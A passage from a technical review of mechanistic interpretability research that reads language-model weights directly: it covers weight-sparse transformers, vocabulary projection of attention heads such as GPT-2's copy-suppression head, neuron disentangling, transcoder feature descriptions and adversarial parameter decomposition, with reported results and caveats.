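The complete model's loss is 3.38, so removing 70% of the weights raises the loss very little. Removing the same share by size, smallest first, harms the model far more than removing the least effective weights. But the remaining 30% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 99 million, and the model has only 2.9 million parameters. When the researchers cut the number of virtual weights to about the number of original parameters, the model performed much worse.

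A better score would probably not change this much, because too many of the weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Some of those averages could be positive by chance, but even counting only weights with a statistically clear effect, tens of percent of the total helped.

Most of the help comes from relatively few weights. From the positive helpfulness in the sample, the researchers estimated that the most helpful 2.4% of the weights would provide 90% of the total, and the most helpful 13.6% would provide 99%. In the full model, those would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. These estimates add up the effects of removing each weight alone, and removing many together may have a different effect.

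Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient, and that researchers need a better basis in which to write the weights, such as one that groups tokens by language or part of speech. Suppose that each of 1,000 word-ending tokens makes each of 1,000 word-beginning tokens more likely. Writing this rule token by token takes a million weights, all of them helpful, while writing it as a connection between two groups takes one.

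The experiment shows that the model is dense when written in tokens and transcoder features, but it does not show that a sparser description exists. The transcoder could also be improved, since several of its features responded to unrelated things. A one-layer model is a favourable case for reading weights because its inputs and outputs are both tokens, whose meaning we know.

### Training a network with mostly zero weights

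Another remedy is to prevent most of the interference during training. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

Sparse weight matrices produce few accidental connections. If one neuron writes to 3 of the 2,000 entries of the residual stream and a later neuron reads from 3, with both sets chosen at random, they share an entry less than 0.5% of the time. Otherwise the virtual weight between them is exactly zero.

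To test whether these models are easier to understand, Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that still performs well when everything else is frozen at its average activation. When sparse and dense models had the same overall loss, the parts found in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections.

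The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so one could plausibly find this circuit without already knowing the task.

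Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested. It does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting how the full network fails on new inputs is better evidence than the size of a circuit.

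However, these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser also raises the loss. Larger models improve the trade-off, but the method had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Gao and colleagues do not expect such networks to match the best models.

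Removing weights from a trained dense model can make its circuits larger. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned vision transformers and found that their circuits contained more attention heads and MLP units than those in the original models.

### Small circuits that the full model does not use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work of Gao and colleagues with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on most comparisons. Their circuits looked interpretable but often did not match what the full model does.

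One test searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods,", the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. A language model has no reason to learn this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that follows it with over 95% accuracy. The normal task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The search can therefore build a mechanism from parts that have other uses in the model.

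Even circuits for sensible tasks had this problem. In the full model, the head that matters for choosing "he" or "she" attends strongly to the name. In the circuit, it attends equally to every word, which still works because the remaining value channels respond only to names. In a circuit for recognising questions, one node distinguished questions from statements, but the same node in the full model did not.

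The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people have different genders, so a circuit could do equally well by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The full model cannot be relying on that shortcut, because it gives the right pronoun 81% of the time when both names have the same gender. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the target on the original sentences, but many of these circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun when the genders were the same.

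Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activation. Drori thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". Gao and colleagues say that their test is not a perfect measure of faithfulness.

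Normalisation can also make a small circuit's loss misleadingly low. Removing most nodes reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the last normalisation step scales up whatever remains. When Drori fixed that step's divisor at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the divisor made the circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another.

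### Why the verdict depends on the text

All of these methods use data to decide which weights matter, even those that start from exact virtual weights. More careful algebra could not remove this dependence, because the same weight can help on one set of inputs and hurt on another.

Two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 2/3, have a virtual weight of 2/3 to themselves and 1/3 to each other. If both features are always active together with value 1, each output is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, which is correct, and removing the weight of 1/3 would make both outputs too small. If the features are never active together, the same weight produces a false signal of 1/3, and removing it improves the output. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that networks can arrange correlated features so that their overlap strengthens the signal.

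*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* measured how well verdicts about single weights carry over to new text. The method sets a weight to zero, finds the tokens where the predictions change most, and has a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passes if keeping the weight only where the rule applies preserves at least 75% of its benefit, and keeping it everywhere else preserves at most 25%. The strictest test averages the scores over ten new samples of text and requires the result to be reliably high:

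| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

In the dense models, most of the explanations that worked on the original text were artefacts of that text. Explanations of the sparse models held up much better on new samples, but these samples all came from the same kind of text as the original.

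The verdict on "IN" and "utions" is limited in the same way. The weight is exact for every text that contains "IN", but it is harmful only because "utions" never comes next in the training data. The same weight would help in a text where it did. Olah and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think it likely that researchers can mostly ignore these weights when checking whether a model is safe, but they are not fully convinced. If the hypothesis is right, a filter that discards weights because they do nothing on ordinary text would also discard part of the explanation for adversarial examples.

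## Attention heads and features of pretrained models, read from weights and checked on text

The mechanisms of ordinary pretrained language models aren't known in advance. One way to find them is to read the role of a head, neuron or feature from the weights and then check that role on running text. For example, if a head's weights map countries to their capitals, the head should raise the logit of "Paris" when the text mentions France, and removing the head should make the model worse at naming capitals.

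### Projecting weights into the vocabulary

Such readings usually rely on vocabulary projection, which rewrites weights as scores for tokens. For an attention head it takes three steps:

1. Take the embedding of a source token, such as "France".
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix. The result is the vector that the head writes when it attends only to "France".
3. Take the dot product of this vector with the unembedding direction of every token in the vocabulary. Apart from the final normalisation, each product is the amount that the head adds directly to that token's logit.

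In a toy model with two dimensions, let "France" have the embedding (1, 0), and let the OV matrix swap the two entries and double them. When the head attends to "France", it writes (0, 2). If the unembedding directions are (0.1, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 0.1) for "Cairo", "Paris" scores 2 and "Cairo" scores 0.2. Repeating this for every source token gives the head's full OV table. Reading a neuron's output takes only the last step, scoring against the unembedding directions, because a neuron always writes along the same vector.

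In a model with several layers, the table is only an approximation, because earlier components add to the vector the head receives, and later components can transform the head's output before it reaches the logits.

A partial remedy on the input side is to pass each token embedding through the first MLP layer before multiplying it by a later head's matrices. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) did this in *Copy Suppression* because the first MLP layer's output largely serves as the token embedding in GPT-2 small. When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after that layer, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

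The output side has no equally simple remedy, so the method is less reliable in early layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, identifies the main limitation as the assumption that intermediate states share a space with the output vocabulary. An early head may write a signal that only a middle layer uses. The projection still gives every token a score in that case, but the scores mean little. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) projected 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B and asked GPT-4o to look for a pattern in each. GPT-4o reported a pattern in 60% to 96% of the heads in middle and upper layers, but in only 20% to 60% of those in early layers. The share was also low in the last layers, and distance from the output cannot explain that drop.

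### A head that suppresses copying

McDougall and colleagues gave one of the most thorough accounts of a single head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero). Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers call this copy suppression.

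Earlier studies had noticed that the head made the correct answer less likely in narrow tasks. McDougall and colleagues then examined the 5% of positions in web text where the head lowered the loss most, and found that 80% of a sample fitted the description. Having found the role this way, they used the weights to work out how the head performs it and whether it would do so for any token.

The head's OV circuit can be written as a full table of source tokens against output tokens. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each token should have a strongly negative entry for itself. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that entry was among the token's ten most negative out of about 50,000. In a random table, this would happen for about one token in 5,000. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The pattern also held on web text, where in 78.24% of the cases in which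 a token received more than 10% of the head's attention, it was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most.

The QK circuit should make the head attend to the token that the model is about to predict. To test this, the researchers used each token's unembedding direction as the query, to represent a confident prediction of that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The matching key scored highest for 95.72% of the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might simply have been matching similar vectors. As a control, they built the queries the same way as the keys, from token embeddings passed through the first MLP layer, and the match became much weaker.

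These tests cover the whole vocabulary, but they assume that the head receives clean vectors that each represent one token. The researchers therefore ran the model on text and removed everything the head does except copy suppression. For each source token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that same token's logit. They also kept only the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the contributions of the rest with averages. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence $D$, and compared this with replacing the head's whole direct output with its average:

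$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{whole head replaced}}}$$

The result was 76.9%, so keeping copy suppression alone left 23.1% of the disturbance that losing the head would cause.

Most of the shortfall comes from the restriction on what the head writes. The explained effect was 81.1% with only that restriction and 95.2% with only the restriction on source tokens. One reason is that the head suppresses related words as well as the word itself. In 42% of the cases from web text, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not first. In 90% of those cases, the top token was a related form, such as "prison" when the text contained "prisons". The ablation keeps only the direction of the exact source token, so it discards much of the suppression of related words.

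The 95.2% figure overstates how well the reading of the QK circuit works, because the ablation uses the model's actual attention for the tokens it keeps. In a stricter test, the researchers recomputed the attention using only the part of the query that lies along each token's unembedding direction, which explained 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised this to 61%. The query must therefore contain something else that matters, orthogonal to the predicted token's direction. The researchers don't know what it represents, so they can explain what the head attends to but not exactly when or how strongly it will act.

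The score also depends on how one measures the effect. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change at each position. The restrictions are not very demanding, since they preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though the head studied scored highest of all.

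The QK test needs no text, so the researchers could also use it to search another model. In GPT-2 medium, it picked out two of the three heads that most strongly suppress the correct name in sentences about two people. This is better evidence for the mechanism than another percentage measured on the original head would be.

### Testing every head for twenty relations

Elhelo and Geva turned vocabulary projection into a search through all the heads of a model. They start from a list of token pairs with a known relation, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo), and look up each source token $s$ in the head's OV table. The head's score for relation $R$ is the share of pairs whose target $t$ is among the $k$ highest entries for $s$:

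$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \in \text{top}_k(s)\,\big]$$

Here $D_R$ is the list of pairs. For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in Llama 3.1 models, whose larger vocabulary has more variants of each word. If the table puts the right capital in the top ten for 30 of 40 countries, the score is 0.75.

A head counts as performing a relation if it scores at least 0.15. Random matrices with the same mean and spread as the trained ones almost never score that high. None did in five of the models. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 did, compared with 250 trained heads.

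The 20 relations include copying, first letters, capitals, antonyms, past tenses and translations into French and Spanish. Elhelo and Geva tested them on six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama 3.1 models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. Heads often perform several relations. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the heads that passed performed relations from more than one of four broad categories, compared with 11% in the larger Llama model.

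To check the scores, they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about France", projected each head's actual output into the vocabulary, and computed the same score from the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, with each head forced to attend only to the source word, the two scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations. With normal attention, the correlation stayed at 0.85 for capitals but fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for last letters. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for copying fell from 0.88 to 0.45. The OV table describes what a head writes once it attends to a word, but on real text the head may attend elsewhere.

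Both scores use the same unembedding matrix, so their agreement cannot show whether the model relies on these heads. For that, Elhelo and Geva removed the highest-scoring heads for each relation and measured accuracy on questions that require it:

| Relation | Pythia 12B, intact | Pythia 12B, heads removed | Llama 3.1 70B, intact | Llama 3.1 70B, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
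| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Object to category | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Removing the same number of random heads reduced Pythia 12B's accuracy on these relations by at most 13% and barely changed the Llama model's. The Pythia results strongly support the readings. In the Llama model, removing 154 heads chosen for turning nouns into pronouns had no effect. The weights may correctly show that these heads contain the relation, but the model's accuracy evidently does not depend on them. Each removal also covers many heads, between 75 and 205 for the relations in the table, so it tests the heads as a group and gives little evidence about any one of them.

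Earlier studies of activations had traced how GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium complete particular kinds of sentences, and had identified heads that copy names, suppress names or supply capitals. The search of the weights found all the main ones, along with 25 similar heads in the small model and 46 in the medium one that those studies had not reported. It missed two heads that the earlier work had described as backups.

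Activation studies can miss what a head does if they use only one kind of prompt. The weights of head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small give it a score of 0.88 for copying names. Its measured score is only 0.23 on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 0.92 on a prompt that repeats one name after another.

Testing for a fixed list of relations misses any that are not on it, so Elhelo and Geva also used the weights to choose examples. For each head, they took the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix enlarges most, listed the top five outputs for each, and had GPT-4o describe the pattern. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year", and another maps historical names to years, such as "Roosevelt" to 1943. GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the heads, but this is an overestimate. In 80% of sampled cases,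 human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern, and in most of the rest, GPT-4o described a pattern that the judges could not see.

### Where heads attend and how they connect

Elhelo and Geva's score leaves out the QK matrix. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, include it by splitting it into pairs of directions with a singular value decomposition:

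$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_n \lambda_n\, q_n k_n^\top$$

Pair $n$ adds $\lambda_n (q_n \cdot x_i)(k_n \cdot x_j)$ to the attention score before scaling, so it raises attention when the current token matches $q_n$ and the source token matches $k_n$. In one head of Llama 3.2 1B, the second-largest pair has a query direction for words about festivals and a key direction for months and holidays. When "pumpkin" follows "Halloween", the head attends back to "Halloween". Setting this pair's $\lambda$ to zero weakened that attention. The same head also has directions that respond to places.

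The directions come from weights, but their descriptions come from a language model that examined text on which each direction is active. Many of these descriptions failed completely when tested. Cho and colleagues also do not treat high scores as evidence that a direction is meaningful, because tests by Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues had found high scores even for random features. Cho and colleagues' formula for attention leaves out the rotary embedding that Llama uses, so it describes attention based on content better than attention based on the distance between tokens.

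Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use weights to find which heads feed which others. In GPT-2 small, each head writes to a 64-dimensional part of the 768-dimensional stream, and its queries, keys and values each read from another such part. The kernel measures how much two of these parts overlap:

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_n$$

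where the $\theta_n$ are the angles between them. The value is 64 if the two parts coincide, and would average 64²/768, or about 5.3, if they were random. Unlike the composition measure of Elhage and colleagues, it ignores how large the weights are, so a few dominant directions cannot decide the result.

The kernel's 20 strongest links into queries and 20 strongest into keys included several that researchers already knew from experiments on text, such as links from previous-token heads to induction heads. More of the older measure's top links involved heads with no known role. But only one of the kernel's top 20 links into values joined two heads with known roles, and the researchers found the links into values hard to interpret. Earlier work had assigned the known roles from the heads' behaviour, so this comparison favours links already found through experiments on text.

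### Several meanings in one neuron

A single projection works poorly for a neuron that serves several purposes, because its list of top tokens mixes them. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split the neuron's weight vector $w$ into directions that each concern a few tokens. They look for a direction $v$ close to $w$ whose vocabulary scores have high kurtosis, meaning that most are near the average and a few are extreme. The method minimises

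$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(v)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $\text{Kurt}(v)$ is the kurtosis of the scores for $v$. After finding one direction, it hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. No text is needed for this step, although the researchers did use activating passages to describe each direction in words.

The test covered 100 neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and two layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each description, a language model wrote passages that fitted it and passages that did not. A description passed if the fitting passages activated the neuron more than the others did. Between 46% and 71% of the descriptions passed, compared with 33% to 49% for features borrowed from sparse autoencoders. The weakest result was in layer 4 of Gemma, the earliest layer tested.

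Removing a direction from the neuron's weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the inputs that matched this direction best, and barely changed it on other inputs. The test partly guarantees this result, because the researchers matched each input to the direction with which it had the largest dot product.

In a more informative test, Avrahamy and colleagues combined the directions into one description per neuron and had a language model judge whether it explained a given activation better than a description based on activations did. On passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, their descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons against a strong method built from the passages that activate a neuron most. Against a simpler method that also used vocabulary projection, they nearly tied on the top 100 passages but did better on passages that activated the neuron moderately and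 on text from another source. Descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations evidently miss some of what it does when it activates less strongly.

### Describing features from transcoder weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues apply the same idea to transcoder features with WeightLens, which picks candidate tokens from the weights and keeps those that activate the feature when the model runs. A token becomes a candidate if its match with the feature's input direction is at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model. WeightLens works upwards through the layers and also adds the tokens that describe strongly connected earlier features as candidates. A description can also include the tokens that the feature promotes in the output, but the method cannot check these.

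WeightLens was compared with two methods that describe features from activating text, using about 250 features per layer. For features that respond to particular tokens, new passages written from WeightLens descriptions activated the feature at least as reliably as passages written from the other methods' descriptions. The activation-based descriptions did better on purity, which measures whether a feature stays inactive on text that does not match its description. A list of triggering tokens can be correct but omit other contexts in which the feature responds.

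WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Early layers had many features tied to particular tokens, while the middle layers of Gemma and Llama had few. This is compatible with the trouble Elhelo and Geva had in early layers. An early feature reads from a residual stream that still resembles the token embeddings, so its input is easy to interpret, but many layers lie between its output and the logits. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that rotary embedding may explain why the middle layers of Gemma and Llama differ from those of GPT-2. When WeightLens failed on a feature, the activation-based descriptions were usually poor as well.

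Tokens reach these features through attention, which varies with the rest of the text. Listing the combinations of tokens that activate such a feature from the weights alone would therefore mean searching an enormous number of possible texts. The companion method, CircuitLens, instead starts with recorded passages that activate the feature. It uses the OV matrices and the recorded attention to calculate which earlier tokens contributed most, and hides the rest. It then groups the passages by the heads and earlier features involved, and a language model describes each group.

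The roles of two features in Gemma would not be clear from the tokens they activate on alone. One, in layer 12, activates on a wide range of nouns with no obvious common theme. The tokens that contribute to its activation are words such as "this", "the" and "former", which suggests that the feature marks things the text has already mentioned. The other, in layer 21, activates on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to make the model write phrases such as "the basis of".

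CircuitLens descriptions drawn from 24 million tokens were competitive with activation-based descriptions drawn from 2.3 billion, and they improved with the larger sample. Adding the tokens from WeightLens made the results less sensitive to the choice of text, but the method still needed text.

### Roles that a table of tokens can hold

A role is easiest to read from weights when it maps one token to another in the same way wherever that token occurs. Examples include copying a name, suppressing a repeated word, naming a capital and forming a comparative. Researchers can test these roles over the whole vocabulary without choosing any text. Elhelo and Geva expect their method to miss idioms and roles that depend on position, because a pair of single tokens cannot express either. A previous-token head, for example, is defined by where it attends, which an OV table does not show.

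It is much harder to tell from the weights when a component will act than what effect it will have. The copy-suppression head has a simple purpose, and its QK circuit matched the expected token across 95.72% of the vocabulary, yet the direction of the predicted token explained only a quarter of the head's effect on real text. The weights therefore support the conditional claim that if the head attends to a given token, it will raise or lower the logits of certain others. Researchers still have to run the model to learn how often the head attends to that token and whether the rest of the model depends on the result.

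## Splitting the weights with the help of data, compared with transcoders

Reading a model head by head or neuron by neuron works less well when its mechanisms don't follow those boundaries. This is often the case, since several heads may implement one mechanism together and a single neuron may take part in several. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into new parts that need not follow these boundaries and that add up to the original weights. It uses recorded text to determine the split, so it is partly a reading of the weights and partly a fit to data.

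### Why the weights alone do not fix the split

The two-by-two matrix from the first section shows what the data contribute. We can write it as a sum of two simpler matrices in many ways, including these:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&1\\0&3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\0&3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5&-0.5\\-1.5&1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

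Each of the simpler matrices has rank one, so it multiplies a fixed vector by the dot product of the input with one direction. If the component only receives multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input needs only one part of the first split, because the other part outputs zero, but it needs both parts of the second. If the component instead receives multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), each input needs only one part of the second split but both parts of the first. Both splits add up exactly to the original matrix, so the weights alone can't determine which is preferable.

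*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed three criteria for splitting a network's weights into parts. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be simple, spanning few layers and few directions. Knowledge that the sky is blue might be scattered over neurons in several layers and still form a single part. Deleting that part should change the network's output only on inputs where the network uses this knowledge.

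### From attributions to random ablation

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, split a network into parts that were each a complete set of weights for the whole network. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered. It then ran the network with only the $k$ highest-scoring parts and adjusted them until the output matched the original network's. The method recovered the correct parts in three kinds of toy network, one of which stored features in superposition. A related method, in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), split a network that stored five features in two dimensions into five subnetworks, one for each feature.

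Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the attribution-based method was impractical for larger networks. Every part took up as much memory as the whole network. The method also worked only for a narrow range of settings, including the right $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. In addition, gradients are often poor predictors of what happens when a part is removed. The paper's stochastic version uses rank-one parts of single matrices. A trained predictor estimates which parts are needed for each input, and random ablations test its estimates. This version found the correct parts in the same toy networks and in two harder ones.

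The stochastic version had faults on language models that had not appeared on the toy networks. Random ablations did little harm, but a deliberate search could find ablations that made the model's predictions worse than random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) therefore introduced an adversarial version, which includes such a search in the training.

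### How adversarial decomposition works

The method writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Part $c$ reads the input along the direction $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is defined as the original matrix minus the sum of the parts, so the parts and $\Delta$ add up to exactly the original matrix. A matrix may have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

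The parts come from the model's weights, but a separate network fitted to data estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of each part at every position in the text. A value of 1 means that the part is needed there, and a value of 0 means that removing any amount of it should make no difference. The remainder always has importance 0. The network is a transformer that receives the model's activations from all layers, including those at later positions in the text. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the decomposed model has.

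To test the estimates, the method gives each part a strength $m_c$ and runs the model with altered matrices:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + r_\Delta\, \Delta$$

Each $r$ is between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from none to full. The model's predictions should stay the same whatever the $r$ values are.

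It would be easier to require only that the predictions survive when all unimportant parts are off together, but a lookup table could pass that test. Suppose our two-by-two component receives the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the decomposition has one part for each:

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\0&3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta = -P_3$$

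These four matrices add up to the true one. On (1, 1), $P_3$ alone gives the correct output, (3, 3), so $P_1$ and $P_2$ look unimportant there. But switching them back on while leaving $\Delta$ off changes the output to (6, 6). Requiring the right output for every combination rules out this table, which resembles the one the cross-layer transcoder learned for the XOR network.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples some at random and searches for harmful ones by gradient ascent. The search matters because small effects tend to cancel in random samples. Suppose 500 unimportant parts each raise a logit by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01. Random strengths typically change the logit by about 0.09, but the search can change it by 5 by keeping only the parts that raise it.

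The same arithmetic shows why we can't expect a decomposition to be completely robust. In a network with superposition, many inactive mechanisms add a little noise to each output, and an adversary that can choose freely among them can always make the noise add up. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict the adversary. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary must use the same strengths on every text in a batch, so it has to find faults that affect many texts. During training, it carries its choices over from one batch to the next.

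The training loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the predictions under the adversary's ablations |
| Random reconstruction | Change in the predictions under random ablations |
| Importance | Total importance of all parts |
| Frequency | Parts that are important at many positions |
| Remainder | Squared size of $\Delta$ |

KL divergence measures the change in the predictions. For the importance and frequency terms, let $n_c$ be the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over all positions in a batch, where the exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. If importances are all 0 or 1, $n_c$ is the number of positions where the part is important. The importance term is the sum of $n_c$ over the parts, and the frequency term is the sum of $n_c \log_2(1 + n_c)$ over the parts.

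The frequency term is included because a single rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms. One part that is important at 500 positions adds 500 to the importance term, and two parts that are important at 250 positions each add the same total. The frequency term is lower for the pair (3,986) than for the single part (4,484), so it favours separating the mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

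### What the parts preserve in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text. They left out the embedding and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, using about 13 billion tokens. At the end, 9,972 parts were live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. About 205 were active at each position.

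The 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so 9,972 rank-one parts cannot add up to all of the weights. The rest of the weights are in the remainder and in parts that are almost never important. The claim that the model does not need these other weights is based on the text used for training.

With the remainder switched off, the model's loss on new text depended on how much of the parts stayed on:

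| What runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the 205 active parts leave out much of what the model learned later.

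The adversary finds larger gaps, even though it ablates only what the method classed as unimportant. Its ablations changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the altered model was far worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the ablations that someone would realistically make, but also think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

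Requiring robustness can also make a circuit much larger. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Without an adversary, the researchers found that the smallest set of parts that predicts "her" had six parts. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and the others respond to the verb. These six parts raised the probability to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation. When the search included an adversary, the circuit had 150 parts and the probability under adversarial ablation was 0.443. The small circuit is easy to understand, but it leaves out the parts that suppress other predictions. Drori's small circuits in weight-sparse models had a similar problem.

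Every combination of parts is a network with the original architecture, including its softmax and GELU neurons, so the method doesn't have to approximate the nonlinearities, though it doesn't explain them either. Many parts feed the same neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients on a single prompt to trace how one part influences another. They acknowledge that the resulting graph shows where information flows but can't be used to compute the model's output.

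They also edited by hand one part that is important when the model is about to complete an emoticon. Changing the part's output direction made the model use "o" as the mouth. Fine-tuning a small add-on with 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects on nearby tokens but more on other text. They call the example cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons.

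### Transcoders on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on this model for comparison. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the rise in loss. For a given number of active units, the decomposition raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder. This held whether they counted active units per matrix, per MLP layer or by the number of parameters involved.

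The comparison favoured the decomposition, however, because it had learned to preserve the model's predictions. The transcoders had learned to reproduce each layer's output, as they usually do. When the researchers trained transcoders to preserve the predictions too, the clear advantage disappeared. The best results then depended on which inputs the transcoders received, either clean ones from the original model or ones that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders:

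| Method | Rise in loss, clean inputs | Rise in loss, inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

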